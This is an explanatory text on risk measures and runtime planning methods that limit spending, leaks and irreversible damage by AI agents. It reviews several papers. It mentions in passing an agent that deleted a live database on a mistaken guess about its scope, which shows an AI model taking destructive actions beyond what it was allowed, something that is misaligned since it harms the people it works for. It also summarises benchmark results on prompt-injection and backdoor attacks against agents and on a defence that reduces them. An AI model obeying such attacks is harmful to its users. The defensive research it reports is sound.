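To apply a limit to a cost that varies from run to run, we also have to summarize that cost as a single number. Suppose the office is comparing two plans for clearing its storage, and measures cost in hours of staff time. Plan A deletes the old files at once and has a task reward of 10. In 99% of runs its cost is zero, but in 1% it destroys the only copy of a contract, which staff spend 100 hours reconstructing. Plan B moves the files to an archive first, has a task reward of 9, and always takes two hours of staff time.

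Let C be the cost of a run. The expected cost weights each possible cost c<sub>i</sub> by its probability p<sub>i</sub>:

$$E[C]=\sum_i p_i\,c_i$$

This is one hour for Plan A and two for Plan B, so on average Plan A is both more useful and less costly.

A chance constraint instead caps the probability that the cost exceeds some level ℓ:

$$P(C>\ell)\le\alpha$$

If ℓ is 10 hours and α is 5%, no more than one run in 20 may lose more than 10 hours. Plan A loses more than 10 hours in 1% of runs and Plan B never does, so both pass.

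Value at risk (VaR) turns this around. It fixes the probability and reports the level:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\inf\{\,q:P(C\le q)\ge 1-\alpha\,\}$$

The value at risk is the lowest cost that at least a fraction 1 − α of runs do not exceed. When α is 5%, it is usually called the 95% value at risk. This is zero for Plan A, because 99% of its runs have zero cost, and two hours for Plan B.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the cost over the worst fraction α of runs. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, write it as an average of values at risk:

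$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_\gamma(C)\,d\gamma$$

The worst 5% of Plan A's runs are the 1% that lost 100 hours and another 4% that lost none. Their average loss is (0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.05, or 20 hours. The same average for Plan B is 2 hours.

Shabadi and Alur also give a second formula, the average cost of all runs at or above the value at risk, and treat the two as equal. They are equal when costs vary continuously, but many of an agent's runs often have exactly the same cost. Plan A's value at risk is zero, so every run is at or above it, and the second formula gives one hour instead of 20. Anyone setting a CVaR limit should check which formula the software uses.

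Entropic risk takes every run into account but gives large costs much more influence. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, define it as

$$\text{ERM}_\beta(C)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln E\big[e^{\beta C}\big]$$

The exponential inflates large costs before the averaging, and the logarithm converts the average back into hours. The score is close to the mean when β is close to zero and approaches the worst case as β grows. Plan A scores 1.7 hours at a β of 0.01 and 54 hours at a β of 0.1, while Plan B scores 2 hours at any β. The value of β depends on the unit of cost, so an office that switched from hours to minutes would have to divide β by 60 to keep the same attitude to risk.

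Entropic risk is easier to plan with than CVaR because a planner can work out the best action one step at a time, backwards from the end of the task. Under CVaR, the best next action can also depend on the total cost of the run so far.

Spectral risk is a family of measures in which the designer chooses how much weight each part of the distribution gets:

$$M_\varphi(C)=\int_0^1\varphi(\gamma)\,\text{VaR}_\gamma(C)\,d\gamma$$

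Here γ runs from the worst outcomes at 0 to the best at 1. The weights φ can't be negative, must average 1 and must never increase as outcomes improve. Equal weights give the expected cost, and putting all the weight on the worst 5% gives the CVaR. An office that cares about both ordinary and bad runs could give each measure half the weight. Plan A would then score 10.5 and Plan B would score 2.

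### Which plan each measure permits

Each measure in the table has a limit of five hours, except the chance constraint, which uses the limit already given. When both plans pass, the planner chooses Plan A because it has the higher reward.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Permitted | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 2 | Both | A |
| Chance of exceeding 10 hours (limit 5%) | 1% | 0% | Both | A |
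| 95% value at risk | 0 | 2 | Both | A |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | 20 | 2 | B only | B |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 1.7 | 2 | Both | A |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | 54 | 2 | B only | B |
| Spectral risk, half mean and half CVaR | 10.5 | 2 | B only | B |

A tighter limit can favour the riskier plan. A one-hour limit on expected cost or value at risk would permit only Plan A, because Plan B's small but certain cost exceeds one hour. The same limit on any of the other measures given in hours would permit neither plan.

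Value at risk ignores the size of any loss rarer than the chosen fraction. If reconstructing the contract took 10,000 hours, Plan A's 95% value at risk would still be zero and the plan would still meet the chance constraint, but its CVaR would rise from 20 to 2,000 hours. This is a strong reason to prefer CVaR for irreversible damage, where the worst outcomes matter most.

However, CVaR depends heavily on the chosen fraction. Plan A scores 100 over the worst 1% of runs, 20 over the worst 5% and 10 over the worst 10%, so an office could make it pass by widening the fraction without changing the limit. Because CVaR is an average, it also can't replace an outright ban. A limit of five hours over the worst 5% still permits a 100-hour loss in one run out of 400. Calculating CVaR also requires knowing that Plan A's loss occurs in 1% of runs, and a planner that samples 100 runs has a 37% chance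 of never seeing it.

### How losses add up across agents

When several agents share a job, the designer also has to decide how to combine their losses. Suppose three agents have losses of 4, 3 and 0.

| Rule | Result | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7 | Money and staff hours |
| Maximum | 4 | The closest a robot comes to an obstacle |
| Whether any harm occurred | 1 (yes) | A secret that must never get out |

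The same work exceeds a limit of 5 if its costs are summed, but not if only the maximum counts. Shabadi and Alur use the maximum for safety, fairness and privacy. The maximum suits a drone avoiding obstacles, because passing two of them at a safe distance doesn't add up to a collision. It is less convincing for privacy, because disclosures accumulate. If ten agents each disclose a detail with a score of 0.3, the maximum is still 0.3.

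If the question is whether any harm occurred, the probabilities grow with the number of agents. When agent i causes harm with probability p<sub>i</sub>, and the failures are independent,

$$P(\text{any harm})=1-\prod_i(1-p_i)\;\le\;\sum_i p_i$$

If five agents each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, at least one fails in 4.9% of jobs. The sum of their failure rates, 5%, is the union bound, an upper limit that holds even when the failures are linked. The same bound applies to separate limits: if each of three limits can be broken in 5% of runs, as many as 15% of runs may break at least one.

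Value at risk can hide this build-up. Suppose each of two independent agents has a 4% chance of a 100-hour loss. The 95% value at risk is zero for either agent alone but 100 hours for the pair, because 7.8% of joint runs include a loss. CVaR avoids this problem because the CVaR of a sum never exceeds the sum of the CVaRs. Here it is 80 hours for each agent and about 103 for the pair. An office can therefore divide a CVaR budget among its agents, and the total will stay within the budget if each agent stays within its share.

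### Choosing a sequence of agents

Shabadi and Alur consider how a planner can choose the least risky combination of agents when several are available for each part of a job. They represent the options as an agent graph, in which each arrow is an agent and the arrows never loop back. Each route from start to finish is a sequence of agents that could do the whole job. In one of their examples, the job is to chart a country's literacy rate over five decades. One route takes its data from UNESCO and the other from the World Bank, and each ends with a second agent that writes the plotting script. An agent's loss is the amount of information it fabricates, and a route's loss is the larger of its two agents' losses.

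The most direct method is to test every route and compare their values at risk. But ten successive choices between two options already give 1,024 routes. BucketedVaR, the algorithm that Shabadi and Alur propose, avoids this by dividing the permitted probability of failure among the agents. If agent i has loss R<sub>i</sub> and receives a share α<sub>i</sub>, and the shares add up to α, the union bound gives

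$$\text{VaR}_\alpha\big[\max(R_1,\dots,R_m)\big]\le\max_i\,\text{VaR}_{\alpha_i}[R_i]$$

The bound depends on how α is divided between the agents. Suppose the first agent has a loss of 10 in 3% of runs, the second has a loss of 8 in 2%, and each has a loss of 1 in all other runs. If an α of 5% is split equally, the first agent's 2.5% share is smaller than its 3% failure rate, so the bound is 10. Shares of 3% and 2% cover both agents' failures and lower the bound to 1, which is the true value.

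To divide α well, the algorithm cuts it into d equal portions and moves through the graph from the start. For each point and each number of portions used so far, it considers every agent that leads there and every way of splitting the portions between that agent and the earlier ones. It runs the agent on sampled inputs, estimates the value at risk, and keeps the partial route with the lowest bound. For a fixed number of samples and portions, the work grows with the square of the number of points, even though the number of routes can grow exponentially.

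The experiments used four simulated control tasks. The agents were control policies trained by reinforcement learning, not LLMs. In DroneNav, a drone can take either of two routes to its target, one with larger obstacles. In 16-Rooms, an agent controls a point moving through a grid of rooms, with 16 possible routes of eight agents each. Fetch uses a robotic arm, and BoxRelay limits how long a player with a small battery carries any one box. The table shows results for an α of 10%, where an exact estimate would cover 90% of new runs.

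| Task | Estimate by BucketedVaR | Estimate after testing every route | New runs within the BucketedVaR estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneNav | −0.330 | −0.330 | 89.8% |
| 16-Rooms | −0.0135 | −0.0135 | 91.2% |
| Fetch | 0.348 | 0.339 | 90.9% |
| BoxRelay | 176 steps | 175 steps | 90.9% |

BucketedVaR chose the same route as the exhaustive search on all four tasks. Both DroneNav routes always reach the target, so the only reason to prefer the one with smaller obstacles is its lower loss. In 16-Rooms the algorithm divided the 10% unevenly, giving one agent none of it and another agent 23% of it.

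The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It allows the estimate to fall short of the target by a margin that shrinks as the number of samples grows. For the 16-Rooms graph, with 10,000 samples, 100 portions and 95% confidence, the margin is about 39 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take roughly 15 million samples. Running a control policy in a simulator costs little, but 10,000 runs of an LLM agent at ten cents each would cost $1,000.

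A second result limits how overcautious the estimate can be if the agents' losses are independent. With unlimited samples and portions, an α of 10% gives an estimate no higher than the level that 90.5% of runs on the best route stay within. In a separate test with artificial losses, the estimates remained reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5, but not when all the losses were identical. With five identical losses, the algorithm would divide 10% into five shares of 2% and report the level for 98% of runs instead of 90%. This overcautious estimate could lead the planner to choose the wrong route. The problem matters for LLM agents built on the same model because they probably share many of their mistakes. Shabadi and Alur add that LLM agents often lack a clear loss function, and that the substitutes, human ratings or a language model as judge, are noisy and may be expensive.

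The algorithm's CVaR estimate can also be wrong because it averages the lowest values at risk found for each number of portions, and these can come from different routes. For example, if Plans A and B are the two routes and the 5% is cut into ten portions, the lowest value is two hours with one portion, from Plan B, and zero with two or more, from Plan A. The average is 0.2 hours, but the true CVaR is 20 hours for Plan A and two hours for Plan B. The estimates were close to the true values in the experiments, where losses varied more smoothly, but for rare large losses it would be safer to compute the CVaR of each shortlisted route separately.

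### Whose attitude to risk counts

These measures don't determine which limit the office should set or how large β should be. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whose attitude to risk should settle such questions when an agent acts for someone else.

According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, there is nothing further to settle. Only the average value of the outcomes matters. If losing 100 hours is more than 100 times as bad as losing one, the cost should already reflect that, and applying CVaR on top would count the same aversion twice. But most people don't choose in this way. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a well-known pair of choices devised by Allais in 1953:

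| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| 2 | 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of nothing |

Most people take the first option in choice 1 and the second option in choice 2. In both choices, switching from the first option to the second replaces an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, so no fixed set of values for the prizes explains the pattern. In experiments by Holt and Laury, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse. An agent that only minimised average cost would often make choices that its user would not.

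Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways of thinking about the agent, as a proxy for its user or as an off-the-shelf tool. A proxy should copy the user's attitude to risk. A tool exists to produce good results, so its developer can set or restrict its attitude to risk. Which view fits may depend on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. A client who values caution only as a means of keeping money has lost nothing, but one who minds having the savings put at risk at all would still object.

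Following the user has clear drawbacks. Some users are reckless, and some are cautious in ways that defeat their own aims, like an investor who avoids every risky asset and ends up with too little to retire on. The developer may also share the legal and moral responsibility for what the agent does. The main objection to developer control is paternalism. Between the extremes, Clatterbuck and colleagues list several compromises, shown here from least developer control to most:

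| Arrangement | How the agent gets its attitude to risk |
|---|---|
| Pure deference | It copies the user |
| Deference with guardrails | It copies the user, except for attitudes the developer considers unreasonable |
| Adjustable default | The developer sets a starting point that the user can partly change |
| Demographic calibration | It adopts attitudes common in the user's section of the population |
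| Menu | The user picks from agents with fixed attitudes |
| Set by context | The developer fixes the attitude for each subject and level of stakes |
| One fixed attitude | The developer sets a single attitude for everyone |

The menu has a precedent in retirement saving. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab in which $10,000 invested in 1970 grows by 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one, with worst losses of 14% and 44% along the way. An office could choose between agents in the same way if developers published how often each one lost files or overspent. Choosing from a menu also requires less of the user than copying does. People's answers about imaginary gambles predict their real behaviour poorly and change with how the question is put. Their descriptions of their general attitude to risk are more reliable,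 but too coarse to yield a precise β.

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes that an agent that doesn't know the user's attitude to risk should assume the most cautious one that is still reasonable. She argues that a driver whose back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to have the belts repaired and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that this counts the harm of exposing people to a loss but overlooks the harm of denying them a gain, as when an overcautious adviser causes an investor to miss out on returns. Treating the loss as worse is already risk-averse, so the rule assumes part of what it is meant to justify.

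That reply is strongest when the same party bears both the losses and the missed gains, as with the office's spending. Leaks are different, because the office gains from a faster job while its customers bear the harm. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers have duties to everyone their products affect, and cite Hansson's condition that imposing a risk on someone is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This supports letting the office set its own spending limit while the developer or the law sets a ceiling on leaks that the office can lower but not raise. Deletion is an intermediate case, because deleting a contract may hurt the customer as well as the office.

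The same distinction matters when an agent does many jobs. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse a single toss but accept 100 of them, since the average gain is $125 per toss and the chance of losing money overall falls to about 7%. Similarly, an office whose agent runs thousands of jobs could reasonably accept more variation in its scanning bill, because cheaper months offset expensive ones. But a customer whose records leak does not benefit from the jobs in which other people's records stayed private.

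## Planning while the agent runs

Once an office has set its limits, software around the agent can apply them during a run without retraining the model. The software can estimate what the rest of a plan will cost, search through several plans, or examine the worst likely results of each step before allowing it. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on spending and on prompt injection.

### Projecting the cost of a plan

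Refusing every call that the agent can't afford keeps it within its budget but doesn't stop it from wasting its money. Suppose the office agent has $50 and pays $40 for a records search, then finds that it needs a $15 scan to finish the job. It has only $10 left, so it can't complete the task.

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* proposes a method called the Monte Carlo Oracle, which simulates the rest of the run before each call. When the agent proposes a call, a second model invents a plausible reply from the tool. This second model is called a world model, because it predicts how the agent's surroundings will respond. The agent reads the invented reply and proposes its next call, and the simulation continues until the agent gives a final answer. The software then allows the first call only if

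$$\sum_{k\ge t} c(\tilde a_k)\le b_t$$

where c(ã<sub>k</sub>) is the price of the simulated call at step k, with the proposed call included, and b<sub>t</sub> is the money left. If the total is too high, the software blocks the call and shows the agent the simulated calls that led to the overspend, so that it can choose another plan.

The world model's replies don't need to be factually correct, because the bill depends on which tools the agent calls. Even a reply with the wrong share price is usually enough to show which tool the agent would call next, as long as the format is right. The oracle counts an agent that stops as having found what it needs, without checking the quality of its work.

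### Why one simulation can mislead

Suppose a scanning service charges $10 per attempt and works half the time, and the agent, with $15 left, retries until it succeeds. In half of all simulations, the first attempt succeeds and the scan costs $10, so the oracle would allow the scan half the time. But the agent needs two attempts on average, which cost $20.

According to the paper, a lucky simulation can lead to a budget overrun. In this example, though, the software would block the second attempt because its price is known and only $5 remains. The agent would instead waste $10 and leave the task unfinished.

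INTENT, the paper's improved version, separates the question of whether a call gives the agent what it wants from the question of what the reply says. A predictor estimates the probability ρ<sub>k</sub> that call k will serve the purpose stated in the agent's reasoning. The world model then writes replies as though every call succeeded, which reveals the agent's intended plan without any detours. To allow for retries, the software divides each price by its probability of success. It accepts the next call if the agent can afford it now and

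$$\gamma\sum_{k\ge t}\frac{c_k}{\rho_k}\le b_t$$

The designer chooses γ. A value above 1 leaves a safety margin, and a value below 1 lets the agent take more chances. In the scanning example, the estimate is now always $20, so with γ at 1 the software refuses the scan when $15 is left.

The formula still estimates an average cost. With $25 left, it would allow the scan, although the agent can afford only two attempts and needs more than two in a quarter of cases. Raising γ to 1.5 would raise the estimate to $30 and block the scan. The formula also assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, so it overestimates the cost if the agent learns from its failures and underestimates it if the call can never succeed, as in some of the retry loops that Khan collected.

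The researchers tested both versions on 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark in which agents answer requests using a large collection of online tools. Each task had 20 tools and a budget of 50 units. The researchers assigned the tools random prices between 5 and 50 units. A language model judged whether the agent had solved the task.

| Method | Solved, GPT-4.1 mini | Within budget | Solved, GPT-5 nano | Within budget |
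|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent doesn't know the prices | 19.1% | 34.5% | 18.1% | 24.7% |
| Agent knows the prices and its spending | 30.9% | 67.2% | 48.5% | 87.6% |
| Best earlier method that enforces the budget | 53.0% | 100% | 57.7% | 100% |
| Monte Carlo Oracle | 58.9% | 100% | 71.4% | 100% |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% | 100% |

GPT-4.1 mini overspent on about a third of the tasks even when told its budget. Every method that enforced the budget stayed within it on all the tasks, including methods that don't use simulation. Simulation let the agent finish more tasks with the same money. INTENT also did better than an agent with only a prompt when the researchers raised or lowered the prices of useful tools by up to 50%.

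The budget covers tool charges but not tokens. With GPT-4.1 mini, INTENT used 1.7 times as many tokens as the agent without price information, and with GPT-5 nano it used 2.4 times as many. The invented prices may also make the problem easier than it is in practice. Because they were random, a cheap tool was as likely to be good as an expensive one, whereas real providers often charge more for better data.

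### Searching a tree of plans

An agent that follows a single plan can spend its whole budget on a dead end. *Spend Less, Reason Better* presents the Budget-Aware Value Tree (BAVT), which keeps several partly completed plans in a tree. Each node holds everything the agent has seen along one path, and each branch is an action. The same language model proposes actions and scores their results.

Because models tend to overrate their own work, BAVT has the model rate the change since the last step instead of giving an overall score. If the latest action helped, the search continues down that path; otherwise, the agent tries something different. Once the score passes a threshold, the agent writes an answer.

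The remaining budget affects which node the search extends next. BAVT picks node i with probability

$$P(n_i)=\frac{V(n_i)^{1/r}}{\sum_j V(n_j)^{1/r}}$$

where V(n<sub>i</sub>) is the node's score and r is the fraction of the budget that remains. There are separate budgets for tool calls and output tokens, and r is the lower of the two fractions. If the tree has two nodes with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the search increasingly favours the better one as the budget runs down:

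| Budget left | Chance of extending the better node |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 94% |
| 10% | 99.9% |

This fixed pattern doesn't account for what the next step costs. In the earlier example of the badly scanned contract, the best action changed from quick to careful and back as the money ran down, which a rule of this kind can't reproduce.

The researchers tested BAVT on four sets of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They compared it with majority voting, which runs independent attempts until the same budget runs out and takes the most common answer. With GPT-OSS-20B and a limit of five tool calls, BAVT got 33.8% of answers exactly right and majority voting got 19.4%. Voting got 33.4% when the limit was 20. With Qwen3-30B, BAVT got 38.6% with a limit of five calls, while voting got 29.3% with a limit of 20.

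A further test with GPT-OSS-20B and ten tool calls added the parts of the method one at a time:

| Method | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 26.8% |
| Tree with nodes chosen at random | 21.5% |
| Tree with scores | 30.9% |
| Tree with scores and the budget rule | 38.8% |

The tree search did worse than voting until scores guided it. Adding the budget rule then improved results by nearly as much as the scores had. However, the token budget doesn't count input tokens, which made up most of the cost in the coding tests by Bai and colleagues, so cutting tool calls to a quarter may not cut the cost to a quarter.

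The paper also proves that BAVT will reach an answer with any desired probability if its budget is large enough, but that budget can be very large. Suppose the best path needs four steps, BAVT never chooses among more than ten nodes, and scores range from 0.1 to 1. Even if the exponent 1/r stayed at 1, a 95% guarantee would require about 1,490 steps under the paper's formula. The tests allowed at most 20 tool calls. The proof doesn't show that the answer will be correct.

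A bigger obstacle for an office agent is that BAVT carries out its actions for real while it searches. Its search depends on being able to return to an earlier node and continue. This works for Wikipedia because searching doesn't change the articles. An agent that has deleted a folder on one branch can't return to a node where the folder still exists, so a tree of plans for the office task would have to simulate deletions and emails.

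BAVT's way of handling an empty budget also suits questions better than actions. If the budget runs out before the agent has an answer, the software makes it answer from the most promising path. A wrong answer to a quiz question does no damage, but a forced decision about which files to delete could cause harm.

### Searching for plans with fewer bad outcomes

BAVT searches for the best answer within a budget but doesn't account for how badly a plan might turn out. Monte Carlo tree search, a related method, can account for this. It simulates many runs from the current state and records the total cost that followed each action. It tries actions with lower estimated costs more often but continues to sample the others.

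Santos and colleagues replace the average cost in this search with entropic risk, which gives large losses extra influence. At each decision, the search tries the action with the lowest value of

$$\hat\rho(a)-u(a)$$

where ρ̂(a) is the entropic risk of the simulated costs after action a, and u(a) is a bonus that is larger for actions the search has rarely tried. Santos and colleagues prove that, with enough simulations, the estimate approaches the lowest entropic risk that any policy can achieve.

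In one experiment, a simulated robot packed groceries and could crush or spill them. It had 40 accidents in 500 runs when β, the setting for risk aversion, was 1, and seven when β was 25. An earlier search method that the researchers adapted to entropic risk had 40 and five accidents at the same settings, so the new algorithm's advantage is its proof rather than a lower accident rate.

The researchers did not test LLM agents. Their other experiments used a problem with four states and a small grid. The grocery results came from searches with 5,000 simulated runs each. If simulating one run of an LLM agent cost one cent, a search of that size would cost $50.

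More caution also requires more simulation, because a cautious estimate depends mostly on rare losses that a small sample is likely to miss. For a single decision, the bound on the estimate's error includes the factor e<sup>2βR</sup>, where R is the largest possible cost. With β at 25 and R at 1, this factor is about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The experiments did far better than such a bound suggests.

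The method also has no budget. It minimises a single risk-adjusted cost, so a designer would have to count an unfinished task as a cost and decide how much harm it is equivalent to. A tree search with a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) would avoid this but is harder to carry out. The cost so far matters under CVaR, so two paths that reach the same state at different costs need separate nodes.

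The search would also have to divide its simulations among many paths. If it spreads 5,000 runs evenly over five actions at each of three decisions, each path gets 40 runs, and the worst 5% is two runs. Neither *Spend Less, Reason Better* nor Santos and colleagues tested a CVaR limit.

### Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety

The method that Pan and colleagues call Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety (TAS) doesn't search whole plans. It examines one step at a time and repeats the following procedure:

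1. The agent proposes an action, and the model generates 200 possible outputs for it.
2. The software gives each output a cost.
3. It sorts the costs and takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5%, with slightly more weight on the highest.
4. It compares this average with what remains of the shared budget, which starts at 20 units.
5. If the average is below the remaining budget, the action goes ahead. If the two are equal, the action goes ahead and the run then ends. If the average is higher, the software rejects the action and asks for a different one. After about three failed attempts, it gives a fixed safe reply and stops.

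When an action goes ahead, the software deducts its actual cost from the budget. The first part of that cost comes from fixed rules:

$$c=b\times f_{\text{action}}\times f_{\text{outside}}\times f_{\text{personal}}+n$$

The base b is 0.5, 2, 6 or 12, depending on how dangerous the call looks. The factor for the type of action runs from 0.8 for reading to 2.2 for irreversible changes. The next factor is 1.8 if the call has an outside target and 1 otherwise. The factor for personal data runs from 1 to 2.5, and n adds up to 2 units for alarming words in the tool's name, such as "payment". For three calls in the office task, assuming no personal data and no alarming words, the rules give:

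| Call | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Delete a file | 6 × 2.2 | 13.2 |
| Email the contractor | 12 × 1.8 × 1.8 | 38.9 |

With a budget of 20, these rules would stop the agent from deleting a second file or sending the contractor any email, although the manager asked for both. GPT-5 mini also scores each call, and the software combines the two scores, so the final score may differ from the one the rules give. An office would still need to adjust the rules to its own work.

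Personal data, outside recipients and irreversible changes all draw on the same budget, but the rules have no term for tokens or computing time.

### How well TAS resists attacks

Pan and colleagues used the benchmarks Agent Security Bench, AgentDojo and Agent-SafetyBench. Agent Security Bench tests direct and indirect prompt injection, as well as backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger for the agent to act on. Agent-SafetyBench gives agents a general safety score. The main tests used Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and the Agent Security Bench figures in the table are averages over these four models.

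| Measure | No defence | TAS |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections that succeed, Agent Security Bench | 76.89% | 45.15% |
| Indirect injections that succeed, Agent Security Bench | 48.60% | 29.73% |
| Backdoor attacks that succeed, Agent Security Bench | 85.19% | 35.19% |
| Tasks completed with no attack, Agent Security Bench | 61.81% | 63.63% |
| Attacks that succeed, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 47.51% | 3.93% |
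| Utility, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 56.74% | 63.32% |
| Attacks that succeed, AgentDojo, GPT-5.2 | 6.78% | 1.36% |
| Utility, AgentDojo, GPT-5.2 | 76.91% | 76.43% |

TAS made attacks less likely to succeed with little or no drop in task completion, but nearly half of the direct injections still worked. The paper's text gives average improvements of about 48% for direct injection and 70% for indirect injection, but the averages in its table correspond to reductions of 41% and 39%. On Agent-SafetyBench, the average safety score rose from 0.40 to 0.66 out of 1. The AgentDojo results for Llama and Qwen are not very informative, because those agents completed only about a tenth of the tasks and attacks on them hardly ever succeeded even without a defence.

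Pan and colleagues also report that TAS wrongly flags 36.68% of harmless cases on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. This is exactly 100% minus its utility of 63.32%. The agent with no defence flags nothing, yet the same calculation gives it a rate of 43.26%. The reported rate therefore seems to count unsolved tasks and can't show how often TAS blocks a harmless action.

To find out which parts of TAS matter, the researchers removed them one at a time. These are the average attack success rates for the same four models:

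| Version | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAS | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| Without the model of how risk passes between steps | 57.2% | 37.8% |
| Without extra weight on the highest costs | 62.5% | 38.7% |
| One sample instead of 200 | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| Average of all samples instead of the worst | 78.9% | 46.8% |
| No budget | 85.5% | 55.0% |

TAS gave almost no protection with a single sample or an ordinary average. This supports measuring tail risk, at least when the danger comes from attacks.

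The result for the extra weights is harder to explain. With the reported settings, the highest of the worst costs gets only about 5% more weight than the lowest. Replacing these weights with equal ones could change the risk estimate by at most about 2.5%, yet the success rate for direct injection rose by 17 percentage points. The test may have changed something besides the weights.

TAS depends on accurate cost scores. When the researchers randomly altered 10% of the scores, direct attacks succeeded about as often, but the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 63.63% to 59.37%. Random errors partly cancel out over 200 samples, but a scorer that always underrated one kind of disclosure would make the same mistake in every sample.

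The researchers report that TAS needs 2.34 times as much computation as an undefended agent, mostly for sampling. An office that pays a provider per token might see its costs rise by a larger factor, because it would have to buy 200 outputs for each proposed action.

These tests mostly measure resistance to attack, and Pan and colleagues don't report separate results for privacy leakage, irreversible damage or resource use. A lower attack success rate is weak evidence that TAS would prevent mistakes an agent makes when it isn't under attack.

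### From safe steps to a safe run

Pan and colleagues aim to limit the tail risk of the whole run, but their procedure checks only the next step against the remaining budget. A run can pass every check and still have a much higher risk than the budget is meant to allow.

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of costing 90 units and otherwise costs nothing. Its average cost over the worst 5% of outcomes is 0.01 × 90 / 0.05, or 18 units, and the extra weights raise this only slightly. With a budget of 20, TAS allows the action. If it ends up costing nothing, the budget stays at 20, so TAS allows the same action at the next step and the one after that.

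Over 20 such steps, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%, so the worst 5% of runs all lose 90 units, four and a half times the budget. Even with perfect estimates, the check only ensures that the next step has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the remaining budget. Over ten steps, the chance that at least one exceeds it can reach 40%.

A more cautious version could deduct the estimated risk of each step whether or not the loss occurs. In the example, the first action would use 18 of the 20 units and the software would block the second. This would limit repeated risky actions, but it would also stop many runs in which nothing had gone wrong.

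The estimates themselves depend on how many outcomes the software samples. Ten samples include an outcome with a probability of 1 in 100 only about 10% of the time:

$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 0.096$$

With 200 samples, the chance rises to 87%, but it is only 18% for an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000. An office whose agent takes thousands of actions a month would eventually encounter such outcomes.

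More samples help only if the model can produce predictions that include the loss. If its predictions relied on the PocketOS agent's reported guess that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, even a million samples might not include the loss of the live database.

### What look-ahead needs to know

To project spending, a planner mainly needs to know which calls the agent will make, so invented tool replies can be good enough. To predict a leak or a permanent loss, it also needs facts that a world model can't safely invent, such as what a recipient already knows or whether a second copy exists. INTENT's success with tool charges therefore doesn't guarantee that similar simulations would work for privacy or deletion.

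Even a perfect simulator may not help if the agent uses it badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact copy of their environment where they could try out actions. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a location, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

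| Model | Average success without the simulator | With the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine models did worse when they could use the simulator. GPT-5 used it in only 21% of cases, while Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost all of them and had the largest drop. When agents had to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every task. The agents often simulated the same actions repeatedly without making progress, or misread the results. Agents that ran more simulations also tended to fail more often, although they may have run more on the harder cases.

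GPT-5 did benefit in the two games where a wrong move can be irreversible. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner stays there. The study did not include Claude or Gemini, and newer models may be better at using a simulator.

The Monte Carlo Oracle and TAS avoid part of this problem because the surrounding software decides when to simulate and compares the result with the budget, but the agent still has to find a better plan after a rejection. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating and comparing several options, since an agent that tests only its favourite plan may just become more confident in a mistake.

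An exact copy of an office's mail system or a supplier's website is also rarely available, so the planner often has to rely on a language model's predictions. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how well three models from 2024 and 2025 could predict what happens on websites and desktop computers. When shown two possible results of an action, the models picked the right one 77–86% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But when they wrote out the whole procedure for a task, only 50–65% of their procedures matched how the software worked.

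Errors in individual steps add up over a long simulation. If a model predicted each step correctly 86% of the time and its errors were independent, only 22% of ten-step simulations would be entirely correct. The true figure could be lower, because predicting a result from scratch is harder than choosing between two possible results.

The models did much better when Mei and colleagues gave them access to tutorials for the software, with 85–95% of their procedures correct. Part of this gain may come from copying, because tutorials were also the source of the procedures the researchers counted as correct. An office could still do the same by giving the planner the office's own rules on backups and access rights, which no general model would have been trained on.

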